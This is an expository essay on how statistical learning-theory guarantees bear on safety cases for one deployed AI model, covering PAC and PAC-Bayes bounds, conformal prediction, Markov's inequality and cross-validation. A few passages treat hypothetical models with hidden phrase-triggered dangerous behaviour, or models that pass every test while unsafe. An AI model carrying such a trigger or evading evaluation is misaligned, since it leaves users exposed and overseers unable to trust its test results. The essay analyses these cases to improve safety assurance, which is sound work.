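# Population-level and individual-model safety claims from statistical learning theory

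## One deployed model and the many that could have been trained

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well programs that learn from examples will do on new examples. Most of its results are about training methods. According to a typical theorem, applying a method to a randomly collected dataset will probably produce a model that makes few errors. But people deciding whether to release an AI system have one finished model, and they need to know whether that model is safe.

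An insurer who knows only that an applicant is a 40-year-old non-smoker prices the policy from the death rate among 40-year-old non-smokers. Similarly, someone who knows that nearly every model from a given training method turns out safe may feel entitled to trust the next one. Judging whether that is reasonable requires defining some terms, starting with "population of models".

### Training as a draw

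A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. A computer sets the weights by starting from random values, then repeatedly measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, a 2026 podcast interview, the theorist Daniel Kunin contrasted this with civil engineering, where the designer of a bridge decides on the bridge itself. The designer of a neural network sets up the process that makes the network, so design choices affect the final product only indirectly.

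The training recipe is everything the designer does decide: the architecture, the data source, the objective, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and its settings. A training run is one execution of the recipe. It needs a particular dataset D and a random seed ξ, a number that fixes the random choices in the run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The statisticians Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, write the result as

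f = A(D; ξ)

where A is the recipe, treated as a function, and f is the model that comes out. A different dataset or a different seed gives a different f.

Since D and ξ are random, f is random too. The training ensemble is the probability distribution over all the models that the recipe could produce, and the deployed model, the one set of weights that people will use, is a single draw from it. Researchers can study the ensemble directly for small networks by training hundreds of models, but this is rarely possible for the largest ones. Jamie Simon, the other guest in the interview for Imbue, compared the situation to the Golden Gate Bridge, which nobody can build ten times to see which version stands up.

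### Three sources of chance

If a developer reports that a system has a 1% chance of failing, the figure could refer to variation in which model training produces, which inputs the model receives, or which output it samples. These are different claims, but they are easy to confuse.

Chance can have a large effect on the outcome of training. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports training one classifier 77 times with the same configuration and data. In 34 of the runs, training collapsed and left a model that gave the same answer to every input. The other 43 models scored from 0.067 to 0.746. The runs differed only in the initial weights, the shuffling of the data and small irregularities in how graphics processors add numbers.

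The error bar usually reported with a test score measures how much the score would change if the testers had picked other questions, not how much it would change if the model were retrained. In an experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned a language model repeatedly, changing only the seed. They kept the test questions fixed and had the model always choose its most likely next word, so neither the questions nor the sampling of answers could contribute to the variation between runs. That variation was roughly twice as large as the ±3.4 percentage points of sampling error that a test of 1,000 questions implies. Until then, the researchers had compared training recipes on the assumption that running the same recipe twice would give the same score.

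Then there is the output. Most language models assign probabilities to possible next words and pick among them at random, so the same weights can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), researchers took nine finished models and ran each one 20 times with different sampling seeds. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, scores varied by up to 15%, with no retraining at all. (With 30 problems, one lucky answer is worth more than three percentage points.)

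For a fixed model, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the questions and a part that comes from sampling the answers. The same rule of probability, applied once more, adds the part that comes from training:

total variance = variance between runs + variance between inputs for a given model + variance between answers to a given input

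A developer can better estimate the effect of the inputs by testing the model on more of them, and the effect of sampling by collecting repeated answers to the same input. Estimating the variance between training runs requires other runs or a theory of them. Once training is over, though, that variance doesn't describe anything users will encounter, because the deployed model's inputs and samples will vary but the training run that produced it will not.

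A claim about a single model still depends on the other two kinds of chance. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) offers mathematical certificates for models that judge other models' output, including its safety. Each certificate holds for one distribution of prompts, one system prompt, one generating model and one way of sampling from it. If any of these changes, someone has to recompute the certificate on fresh labelled data.

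### Model risk and algorithm risk

The distinction between the one model and the many has a standard mathematical form. Let ℓ be a loss function, which assigns a cost of zero or more to each output. In a safety setting it might be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The model risk of a fixed model f is its expected loss on a new input X with correct response Y:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with f held fixed

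If the model samples its outputs, the average runs over those as well. Algorithm risk uses the same expression but averages over the training too:

R(A) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with f = A(D; ξ) and with D and ξ also random

To connect them, take the average in two stages. First hold the model fixed and average over new inputs, which gives R(f). Then average that number over all the models that the recipe could have produced. The result is

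R(A) = E[R(f)]

so algorithm risk is the mean of model risk over the training ensemble.

Luo and Barber point out that researchers often treat the two quantities as interchangeable. A paper might claim that logistic regression, as a method, performs well on some problem, and support the claim by testing one fitted model on held-out data, which is evidence about that model. Which quantity matters depends on the purpose. An analyst about to deploy a model cares about R(f), while a statistician proposing a new method cares about R(A), because other people will apply the method to other data.

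Two training recipes can have the same average risk but produce unsafe models at different rates. Suppose every model from recipe one produces harmful output on 2% of inputs, while nine in ten models from recipe two never produce any and one in ten does so on 20% of inputs. Both recipes have an algorithm risk of 2%. If the limit for a safe model is 5%, recipe one never yields an unsafe model and recipe two yields one in every ten runs. The algorithm risk and the fraction of unsafe runs are both population-level claims, meaning statements about the ensemble, but the first does not determine the second. "This model produces harmful output on fewer than 5% of inputs" is an individual-model claim, and someone with a finished model from recipe two still does not know whether that claim is true.

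### What a safety case is about

Release decisions depend on claims of that last sort, and a safety case is the document meant to establish them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. It has four components. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope lists the conditions under which all this holds. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the system's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year.

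Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to aviation, railways, defence, medicine and other fields. Several of these industries had previously assured safety through compliance with design rules. A safety case has to address the outcome, so showing that the developer followed good practice or used the best available tests is not enough unless the argument explains why that makes the system safe. Buhl and colleagues also write that a safety case "only applies to an individual system", unlike a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for all its advanced models.

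A deployed AI system is built around one set of weights. If a training recipe yields nine harmless models and one dangerous one, and the developer deploys the dangerous one, the other nine do not reduce the risk. Instructions, filters, monitoring and the software tools around a model also affect what it does, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists fine-tuning and deployment context among the things that shift its risks. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so a safety case made beforehand describes a model that is no longer in use.

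In other proposals, the weights keep changing during deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes training the model throughout deployment so that its error rate does not rise as conditions change. The safety case then covers a sequence of models. The sketch restricts this plan to settings where a few errors do little damage. Where even a few errors could be catastrophic, correcting the model afterwards would be too late, and its developers would need some guarantee in advance.

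A safety case can still include evidence about the training recipe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for advanced AI have so far relied too heavily on tests at the point of deployment. They point out that aeroplanes are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument for safety. They want a safety case to cover the whole life of a system, including how its developers trained it. This is a good reason to collect evidence about training recipes, but it doesn't settle how such evidence supports a conclusion about one particular model.

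### A physics of learning

Some of that evidence might one day come from theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mathematical science of neural network training is taking shape, and proposes to call it learning mechanics. The paper models this science on physics. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume and temperature without following individual molecules, and the prediction improves as the number of molecules grows. Learning mechanics would similarly describe coarse aggregate statistics of training, and it would favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

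In one of their examples, training is a walk downhill over a landscape whose height is the network's error. The landscape's sharpness is roughly how strongly it curves in its steepest direction. When each step uses the full dataset, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays near that value. This happens in both large and small networks, so anyone who knows the step size can predict the eventual sharpness of a network that nobody has trained yet. But an inspector can't use this regularity to find out what the network has learned to do.

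The paper expresses the hope that the theory will supply rigorous foundations for safety work, and notes that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan welcomed the paper but found its applications weak, apart from some rules for choosing training settings when scaling up a model. His more serious objection was that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. An auditor might want to know whether a model contains a rule that makes it behave differently when a certain phrase appears, which no law about the average training run will reveal.

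Simon and colleagues concede much of this in advance. They write that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the features and algorithms inside a trained network, and they expect their theory to support it. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal activity, or that a given computation sits in a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when such assumptions hold and explain how the mechanisms form. It would help an auditor as optics helps someone who uses a microscope. That seems a fair answer to Chan, but it is a forecast, and Simon and colleagues themselves describe interpretability as still a largely qualitative science.

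A commenter under *Quick Paper Review* compared two kinds of material property. Behaving like a gas is generic and hardly depends on the details of how the particles interact, while fracture strength can depend quite sensitively on the particular sample. If safety is like gas pressure, knowing the training recipe is nearly enough to judge a model's safety, and findings that separately trained networks converge on similar internal representations are encouraging. If safety is more like fracture strength, someone has to examine the deployed model itself. Learning mechanics does not yet establish which comparison fits. Its proponents expect it to break down in small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and a recipe's rare unsafe model could easily be one of them.

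### The actuarial argument

The insurer's reasoning, carried over to AI models, runs as follows.

1. At most a fraction p of the runs of this recipe yield an unsafe model.
2. The deployed model is a member of that population, with no known relevant difference from the others.
3. So a confidence of about 1 − p that this model is safe is justified.

Support for the first premise could come from retraining a model many times and counting how often the result is dangerous, or from a theorem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) contains such a theorem. It bounds the probability that training, at a given step, has arrived at a dangerous predictor, where "dangerous" is defined by a specified harmful event and a safety threshold. The proof sorts the possible predictors into bands by their loss. Within a band, a predictor is dangerous only if it deviates in a coordinated way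 across many dimensions, so dangerous predictors make up a very small share of those that random initialisation would give. Training could reach them much more often than that only if the landscape that guides the optimiser contained information about where they are. Adding up the bands gives the bound. The argument depends mainly on the claim that the landscape contains no such information, which is a claim about real training and would need its own evidence.

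The second premise places the model in a reference class, the group whose statistics are used to assign a probability to a single case. Any model belongs to many such groups, such as all runs of this recipe, all runs that reached a similarly low loss, and all models that this company has released. The fraction of unsafe models may differ between groups. Philosophers call the step from the two premises to the conclusion direct inference. It goes from "a proportion p of the class has the property" to "this member has it with probability p".

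Even if every step is sound, the conclusion may be weaker than it looks. If p is 1%, we have 99% confidence that the model is safe. But the sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event with 1,000 deaths. A 1% chance that the model is unsafe fits within that limit only if an unsafe model would have less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing such an event, which is a fairly low risk for an unsafe model. For catastrophic risks, either p has to be tiny or the argument needs other evidence.

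Evidence about a particular model sometimes makes the population figure irrelevant. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, 44% of 77 identical training runs collapsed, so someone who knew only that would give a new model a 56% chance of not having collapsed. A handful of test inputs would show whether it had, because a collapsed model gives the same answer to all of them. The actuarial argument matters more when testing cannot distinguish the models so easily. If an unsafe model would behave well in every test its developer can think of, the usual results of the training recipe may be most of the evidence anyone has.

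## What the probability in a learning-theory guarantee ranges over

The actuarial argument requires a probability, and learning theory offers many. A typical guarantee states that a model's risk is at most a small number ε, and that this limit fails with probability at most δ, which is also small. The oldest framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is named for these two conditions. A model is "approximately correct" if its risk is at most ε, and "probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ. Anyone using such a theorem in a safety case first has to establish what was treated as random in calculating δ. Often it was the dataset, and sometimes it was the model or the test questions.

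### Bounds for every model at once

Suppose a recipe can only produce models from some class F, such as all possible settings of the weights in one architecture, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. Let R̂(f) be the training error, meaning the average loss of f on the n examples in the training set D. The uniform PAC bound, in the version that Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, take as standard, is:

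with probability at least 1 − δ over D, for every f in F: R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2C(F) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

C(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its models can fit purely random labels.

The only random quantity is the dataset D, which must consist of n independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs. Once D is drawn, the inequality either holds for every model in the class or fails for at least one. If it holds for every model, it holds for the deployed model in particular, whichever one the optimiser reached and whichever seed the developer used.

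Raising the confidence level loosens the bound only slightly. With a million examples, the last term is 0.15 percentage points for δ = 1% and 0.32 points for δ = one in a billion. The term 2C(F) can be much larger. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, and for a class that does so perfectly, 2C(F) is 1, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

A model can be good even when the bound for it is useless. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that low complexity is sufficient but not necessary for a small gap between training error and risk. The risk of a given model depends on that model and the distribution of inputs, not on which other models the architecture could have represented or what training would have done with other data.

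### Averages over a distribution of models

PAC-Bayesian theory gets tighter bounds by replacing the worst case over F with an average. Before seeing the data, the analyst picks a "prior" distribution π over models. Training then yields a "posterior" distribution ρ, which might be the trained weights plus random noise. A common form of the bound is:

with probability at least 1 − δ over D, for every ρ: E_ρ[R(f)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂(f)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

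E_ρ is the average over models drawn from ρ, and KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ has moved away from π.

δ still refers to the draw of the dataset, but the guarantee after training is about the average model under ρ. Leblanc and Germain (2025) stress in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that this gives no guarantee for any single model. A developer could get round the problem by drawing a new model from ρ for each input, since the risk of that randomised system is exactly E_ρ[R(f)]. People rarely want such a system, and Leblanc and Germain give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer.

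"Disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds apply to one sampled model. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, describe several, and one of them leads to:

with probability at least 1 − δ over D and over f drawn from ρ: R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((ln(ρ(f)/π(f)) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

This bound no longer contains averages over models, and the divergence is replaced by the ratio of the chosen model's probability under ρ to its probability under π. δ now covers both an unlucky dataset and an unlucky draw of the model. Bastian and colleagues propose learning ρ, drawing one model from it, and deploying that model with its certificate.

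This comes close to what a safety case needs, but *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) calls such single-draw bounds the hardest to obtain. They also require the model to be drawn at random, as Leblanc and Germain note. If a developer draws 100 models and keeps a favourite, the chance that the favourite violates its bound may be up to 100δ, so the developer should compute the certificate with δ/100 instead. Someone must also be able to calculate ρ(f), which is easy if ρ consists of trained weights plus noise from a known distribution. For an ordinary training run of a large network, however, nobody can write down the distribution of the final weights.

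### Averages over the whole ensemble

It is also possible to average over the datasets. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) ranks guarantees by how specific they are, and puts this type at the bottom. For a loss between 0 and 1, the classical example is:

E[R(f) − R̂(f)] ≤ √(I(f; D) / 2n)

I(f; D) is the mutual information between the model and its training data, roughly how much someone could learn about the data by looking at the model. The bound has no δ because the expectation already averages over everything δ would cover.

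Statistical-physics calculations also give an average of this kind. They typically average the risk over datasets and over the networks that training could reach from each dataset, in the limit where the numbers of weights and examples grow to infinity at a fixed ratio. The result is the algorithm risk R(A). Physicists then apply it to single networks on the grounds that risk is "self-averaging", meaning that its fluctuations from one run to the next vanish in the limit. Self-averaging is a separate claim, and it needs its own proof or measurement for a network of finite size.

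Conformal prediction shows what can go wrong without it. This is a method for attaching error margins to a model's answers, so that the true answer falls within the margin at least, say, 90% of the time. In the "split" version, the developer takes a finished model, runs it on n calibration examples that it has not seen, records the size of each miss, and sets the margin just wide enough to cover slightly more than 90% of the misses. If C(X) is the resulting set of answers for input X and α is the permitted failure rate, the basic guarantee is:

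P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Statisticians call this marginal coverage. The probability is over both the new input and the data the developer used to build the margins. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case this permits. With α = 10%, nine datasets in ten could give margins that always contain the true answer, while a developer with the tenth would get margins that never do. Average coverage would still be exactly 90%, as promised.

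Training-conditional coverage rules this out, up to a chance δ:

with probability at least 1 − δ over D: P(Y is not in C(X), given D) ≤ α

Split conformal prediction comes close to a training-conditional guarantee without modification. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), if no two misses are exactly equal in size. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and just under 1 point with 999. A slightly wider margin then turns the marginal guarantee into a training-conditional one.

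Full conformal prediction uses the same data for fitting and calibration. Bian and Barber prove that, without further assumptions, the worst case can happen. In their counterexample, the learning algorithm assigns each data point a position on a clock face and adds the positions up. If the total lands in one particular tenth of the dial, the model is far off on every new input but looks accurate on the training data. They call such algorithms "extremely unrealistic", since changing one data point can alter every prediction, but the algorithm meets all the conditions of the marginal guarantee.

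### A test of the finished model

When a developer tests a finished model on m fresh examples, the training run drops out of the mathematics:

with probability at least 1 − δ over test sets: R(f) ≤ R̂_test(f) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

R̂_test(f) is the model's average loss on the test. The model is fixed, and only the choice of test examples is random. The size of the architecture doesn't matter, nor does how erratic the training recipe is, but the test examples must come from the distribution the model will face in use.

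The bound needs a correction if the developer uses the test to choose among candidates. Kawaguchi and colleagues give a version for K candidates, where the margin depends on K only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples and δ = 10%, their formula gives a worst-case margin of about 2.2 percentage points for one model and 6.9 for a billion. If the test results guided the search, K must include every model the search could have reached, even those it did not.

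The calculation is simpler when a model makes no errors in testing. A model that fails on a fraction r of inputs passes all m independent tests with probability (1 − r)^m, which is at most e^(−rm). So after m tests without a failure, the evaluator can assert R(f) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ. For 3,000 tests and δ = 5%, this limit is about one failure in 1,000 inputs.

### What δ measures

The last result does not imply that there is a 5% chance that this model fails on more than one input in 1,000. Suppose every model is either good, and never fails, or bad, and fails on exactly one input in 1,000. An evaluator certifies a model as good if it passes 3,000 tests. A bad model passes all 3,000 with probability 0.999^3000, or about 5%.

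With the same test and the same δ, the chance that a certified model is bad depends on the recipe that produced it. If one run in 1,000 yields a bad model, that chance is 0.005%. If half the runs do, it is 4.7%. If 99% do, it is 83%, because the few bad models that pass the test still outnumber the good ones.

On the frequentist reading, a probability is a long-run frequency, and δ is the error rate of a method. An evaluator who uses this test on every model will wrongly certify at most 5% of them. The risk of any particular model is a fixed, unknown number, so a frequentist won't assign a probability to the statement that the model is bad. The advantage of this reading is that the 5% limit holds whatever recipes the models come from, and nobody has to guess how common bad models are. But the 5% is a share of all the models tested. If 10,000 models come from the worst of the three recipes,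 the evaluator issues about 590 certificates, and about 490 of them are wrong, which is still under 5% of the 10,000 models tested.

On the Bayesian reading, a probability is a degree of belief, so "this model is bad with probability 4.7%" is meaningful. The claim requires a prior, which is the probability, assigned before any testing, that the model is bad. In the example, the prior came from the recipe's track record. In practice, the prior is usually the most disputed part of the calculation.

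Despite its name, PAC-Bayes belongs with the frequentist methods here. The prior π need not represent anyone's beliefs, and the posterior ρ need not come from Bayes' rule. The theorem holds for any π that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. A poor choice of π only makes the bound looser, whereas a poor prior in a Bayesian calculation gives the wrong answer.

Every δ in the guarantees above is an error rate in this sense. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, describe δ as the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to too many misses. Kawaguchi and colleagues attribute some of the confusion about deep learning to theorists and practitioners using the terms "expected risk" and "generalisation" in different settings. Theorists make statements about datasets that nobody has specified yet, while practitioners work with one particular dataset.

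### From the average to one member

Suppose that all anyone knows about a recipe is its algorithm risk, R(A) = ε. Risk cannot be negative, so if a share s of runs has risk of at least kε, those runs alone contribute at least s × kε to the average. Since the average is ε, s can be at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality:

P(R(f) ≥ kε) ≤ 1/k

If the average risk is 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 inputs, the inequality with k = 100 permits 1% of runs to have a risk of 10⁻² or more. This happens if 1% of runs have a risk of exactly 10⁻² and the rest have a risk of zero, which gives an average of 0.01 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴. If 100 developers each train one model with this recipe and serve a million requests a day, they see 100 failures a day each on average, but in a typical group 99 of them see none and one sees 10,000.

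Markov's inequality also gives a much weaker bound as the required confidence rises. To be 99% sure about a single run, a developer has to allow for a risk 100 times the average. For 99.999% confidence, the factor is 100,000, so an average of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of 10, which is uninformative because risk can't exceed 1. The uniform bound and the test-set bound depend instead on ln(1/δ), which rises only from 4.6 to 11.5 over the same range.

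A distribution reaches Markov's limit exactly only if the quantity is always either zero or equal to the threshold, as *The wrong direction of Jensen's inequality is algorithmically right* (2022) notes in another context. Some versions of the one-inclusion graph algorithm, a classic method for learning yes-or-no labels, come very close to the limit. The algorithm's average error is the best possible, and Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that its error is also near the best possible with high probability. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) shows that some versions keep the optimal average but, with probability of about δ, have an error that matches Markov's limit up to a constant factor.

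In the simplest case that Aden-Ali and colleagues consider, there are 2n possible inputs, and the correct label is always "no". The learner is trained on n of them, and its only other information is that at most one input is a "yes". They mark roughly one in 2n of the possible training sets as bad. After a bad training set, the algorithm answers "yes" to every input outside that set, so it is wrong half the time. The hard part is choosing the bad sets so that the instructions for one never contradict those for another, and they use an error-correcting code to do this. Bad sets are so rare that they barely raise the average error. The construction is deliberately perverse, so it is no evidence that ordinary training behaves this way, but it proves that an excellent average alone cannot rule out such failures.

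One remedy is to train more than once. By Markov's inequality, each run has at least a 50% chance of producing a model with risk no greater than 2ε. If a developer trains ten models on separate datasets, the chance that all ten exceed 2ε is at most one in 1,024, and the developer can then use a held-out test to pick a good one. Aden-Ali and colleagues discuss this technique under the name "confidence boosting". It multiplies the amount of training required, and it works only if the test can distinguish good models from bad ones.

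Leblanc and Germain take a different route, through the overlap between one model's errors and everyone else's. Take the inputs on which model f errs, and let a be the average share of the ensemble that errs there too. The errors on those inputs alone contribute a × R(f) to the ensemble's average risk, so

R(f) ≤ R(A) / a

If at least half the ensemble shares each of f's mistakes, f has at most twice the average risk. This holds when f is a majority vote of the ensemble, because the vote is wrong only when at least half the models are. When a model has a flaw that few others share, a is tiny and the bound is weak. In the example with 1% of bad runs, a bad model shares its mistakes with at most 1% of the ensemble, so the bound is 10⁻⁴/0.01 = 10⁻², the same as Markov's inequality gives.

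### When the two claims nearly coincide

This changes if the risk is nearly the same in every run. Suppose the average is again 10⁻⁴, but the standard deviation between runs is only 10⁻⁵. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/s² of runs lie s or more standard deviations from the mean, so with s = 10, at most 1% of runs have a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁴ or more. Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 1% have a risk of 10⁻² or more, a threshold 50 times higher. The example that attains Markov's bound has a standard deviation of about 10⁻³, ten times the mean. When risk is as concentrated as it is here, and the safety limit is not right next to the average, "the average model from this recipe is safe enough" and "this model is safe enough" are almost the same claim.

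A common mathematical reason for concentration is stability. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ if swapping one training example for another never changes its loss on any input by more than γ. No single example then matters much, and good and bad luck across many examples tend to cancel out, as they do in a long series of coin tosses. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* quotes a theorem for deterministic algorithms of this kind, with a loss between 0 and 1:

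with probability at least 1 − δ over D: |R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ c₁ γ ln(n) ln(1/δ) + c₂ √(ln(1/δ) / n)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The factor of 1/δ from Markov's inequality has become ln(1/δ). This ties the risk of the trained model to its own training error, which the developer can measure.

Bian and Barber saw the effect of stability in a simulation. In each of 200 trials, they fitted a linear model to a new dataset of 500 points and used full conformal prediction with a target of 90% coverage. With 125, 250 or 1,000 input variables, coverage stayed close to the target across datasets. With 500 variables, as many as there were data points, the fit became extremely sensitive to individual points. The miss rate then varied widely and was well above 10% in a large fraction of the trials. Split conformal prediction kept coverage close to the target in every setting, including one where its underlying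 model was just as unstable, because it calibrates the finished model on separate data. Bian and Barber left open whether assuming stability would be enough to ensure that full conformal prediction has coverage near the target for most datasets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms* (2024) has since derived guarantees under that assumption.

A theorem about swapping training examples in a deterministic algorithm does not cover variation from the random seed. The sensor classifier's many collapsed runs all used identical data, so for modern networks that variation needs separate evidence, mostly from measurement.

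A concentration bound also covers only the quantity it was proved for. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) construct pairs of networks with the same architecture that both make no errors on the training or test data. One network is robust, meaning that small changes to those inputs never alter its answers. In the other, a tiny random change to the inputs will almost always flip the answer on nearly half of the data points. The two networks' weights can be arbitrarily close. The data lie exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary, but the loss at those points cannot show this. Bastounis and colleagues chose the data distributions to produce this effect, so the result does not establish how common such pairs are in practice.

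The same can happen with rare failures. Suppose that the risk of every model from a recipe lies within 1% of 10⁻⁴, and that half of the models do something dangerous when a certain phrase appears, which happens in one input in a billion. The dangerous behaviour adds at most 10⁻⁹ to a model's risk, a thousandth of the permitted deviation of 10⁻⁶. The models' risks can therefore stay this close together even though a randomly drawn model has a 50% chance of having the dangerous behaviour.

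## Testing a training procedure versus testing a trained model

If no theorem establishes that risk barely varies between training runs, a developer can try to check this by experiment. The obvious experiment is to train a model and test it on data it has not seen. Depending on the details, the result may describe the model or the training procedure, and the two are easy to confuse.

### What cross-validation estimates

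Cross-validation is a standard way to estimate prediction error when data are scarce. An analyst divides the dataset into, say, ten folds, trains a model on nine of them and records its errors on the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each fold has served once as the test set, then averages the errors. Usually the analyst then trains a final model on all the data and reports the average as that model's expected error, even though none of the averaged errors came from that model. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-validation as a way to evaluate a "modeling strategy" rather than any one model.

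Ordinary least squares fits a linear formula by choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) proves that, for this method, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error, given the input features. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, with normally distributed noise of constant variance.

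The true error of the final model depends only on its coefficients. The cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the observed and fitted responses. This is because adding the same linear function of the features to every response shifts every fitted model by exactly that function, so the prediction errors and the estimate don't change. Given the features, the coefficients and residuals are independent when the noise is normal, which is a classical result, so the true error and its estimate are independent too.

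Bates and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of two datasets that share the same features but have separately drawn responses. Cross-validation on the second dataset estimates the error of the model trained on the first exactly as well as cross-validation on the first does. So if unlucky noise in the first dataset has made its model unusually bad, the model's cross-validation score does not reflect this.

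That score can still be a good estimate of the model's risk, because that risk may be close to the average. The theorem implies that the score estimates the average risk better than it estimates the particular model's risk, and the difference is the variance of model risk around the average. This difference becomes negligible when the dataset grows and the number of features stays fixed. When the number of features grows in proportion to the dataset, the difference remains comparable to the sampling error in the estimate.

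The theorem does not cover other kinds of model, including neural networks. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the true error. They also found that the estimate weakly tracked the true error in linear models with regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. The theorem does prove that a respectable test score computed from a model's own training data can lack any information about what distinguishes that model from others like it.

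A held-out test avoids the problem if the developer deploys the model they tested. But many analysts retrain on all the data after the test, because more data usually gives a better model. The model they use is then not the one they tested, and for least squares, Bates and colleagues show that the independence result applies again.

### Error bars that were too narrow

Bates and colleagues also found a problem with the margin of error. They simulated datasets with 90 observations and 1,000 features, of which only four had any effect, and fitted a regularised logistic regression to each. The usual confidence intervals, computed from the cross-validation errors, should miss the true error 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time.

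The usual formula wrongly treats the 90 recorded errors as independent, even though each observation is test data for one model and training data for the other nine. In this simulation the formula gave a variance about 2.65 times too small, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times wider. In a larger set of runs with the same design, the intervals missed the fitted model's error 28% of the time and the average error over training sets 30% of the time. This failure therefore does not come from confusing the model with the training procedure, and it would remain even if the analyst cared only about the procedure.

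Bates and colleagues propose "nested" cross-validation, which runs cross-validation on part of the data and compares the result with the errors on a held-out fold. This reduced the miss rates to 13% and 14% but required about 1,000 times as many model fits. Statisticians are still working on corrections that need less computation. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) proposes estimating the correlation between folds and widening the intervals to match.

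### How much data it takes to certify a recipe

Luo and Barber prove that a better test could reduce the effort of measuring algorithm risk only slightly. They use EvaluateModel to mean the task of estimating R(f), and EvaluateAlg to mean the task of estimating R(A) for training sets of size n.

Their theorem covers "black-box" tests. The tester has N data points and can run the recipe as often as they like, on real, resampled or invented data and with any seeds. They can inspect every resulting model in full. The only thing they cannot do is read the recipe's code and reason about it. The test should certify recipes whose risk is below a limit τ, and it must wrongly certify a recipe with probability at most α, whatever the recipe and the data distribution. Its power is the probability that it certifies a recipe that deserves it. If losses are bounded and there are infinitely many possible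 data points, then, apart from a small correction to τ that vanishes as N grows:

power ≤ α(1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n)

R is the recipe's true algorithm risk, and R_max is the highest risk any model could have on this data. The exponent N/n is the number of separate training sets the data would fill. When the right-hand side exceeds 1, the bound no longer restricts anything.

For a perfect training procedure (R = 0), with α = 0.05, τ = 0.1 and R_max = 1, the power with one dataset's worth of data is at most 0.05 × (1 + 0.1/0.9), or about 0.056. A tester who ignored the data and certified training procedures at random 5% of the time would do almost as well. Power near 1 requires about 28 datasets.

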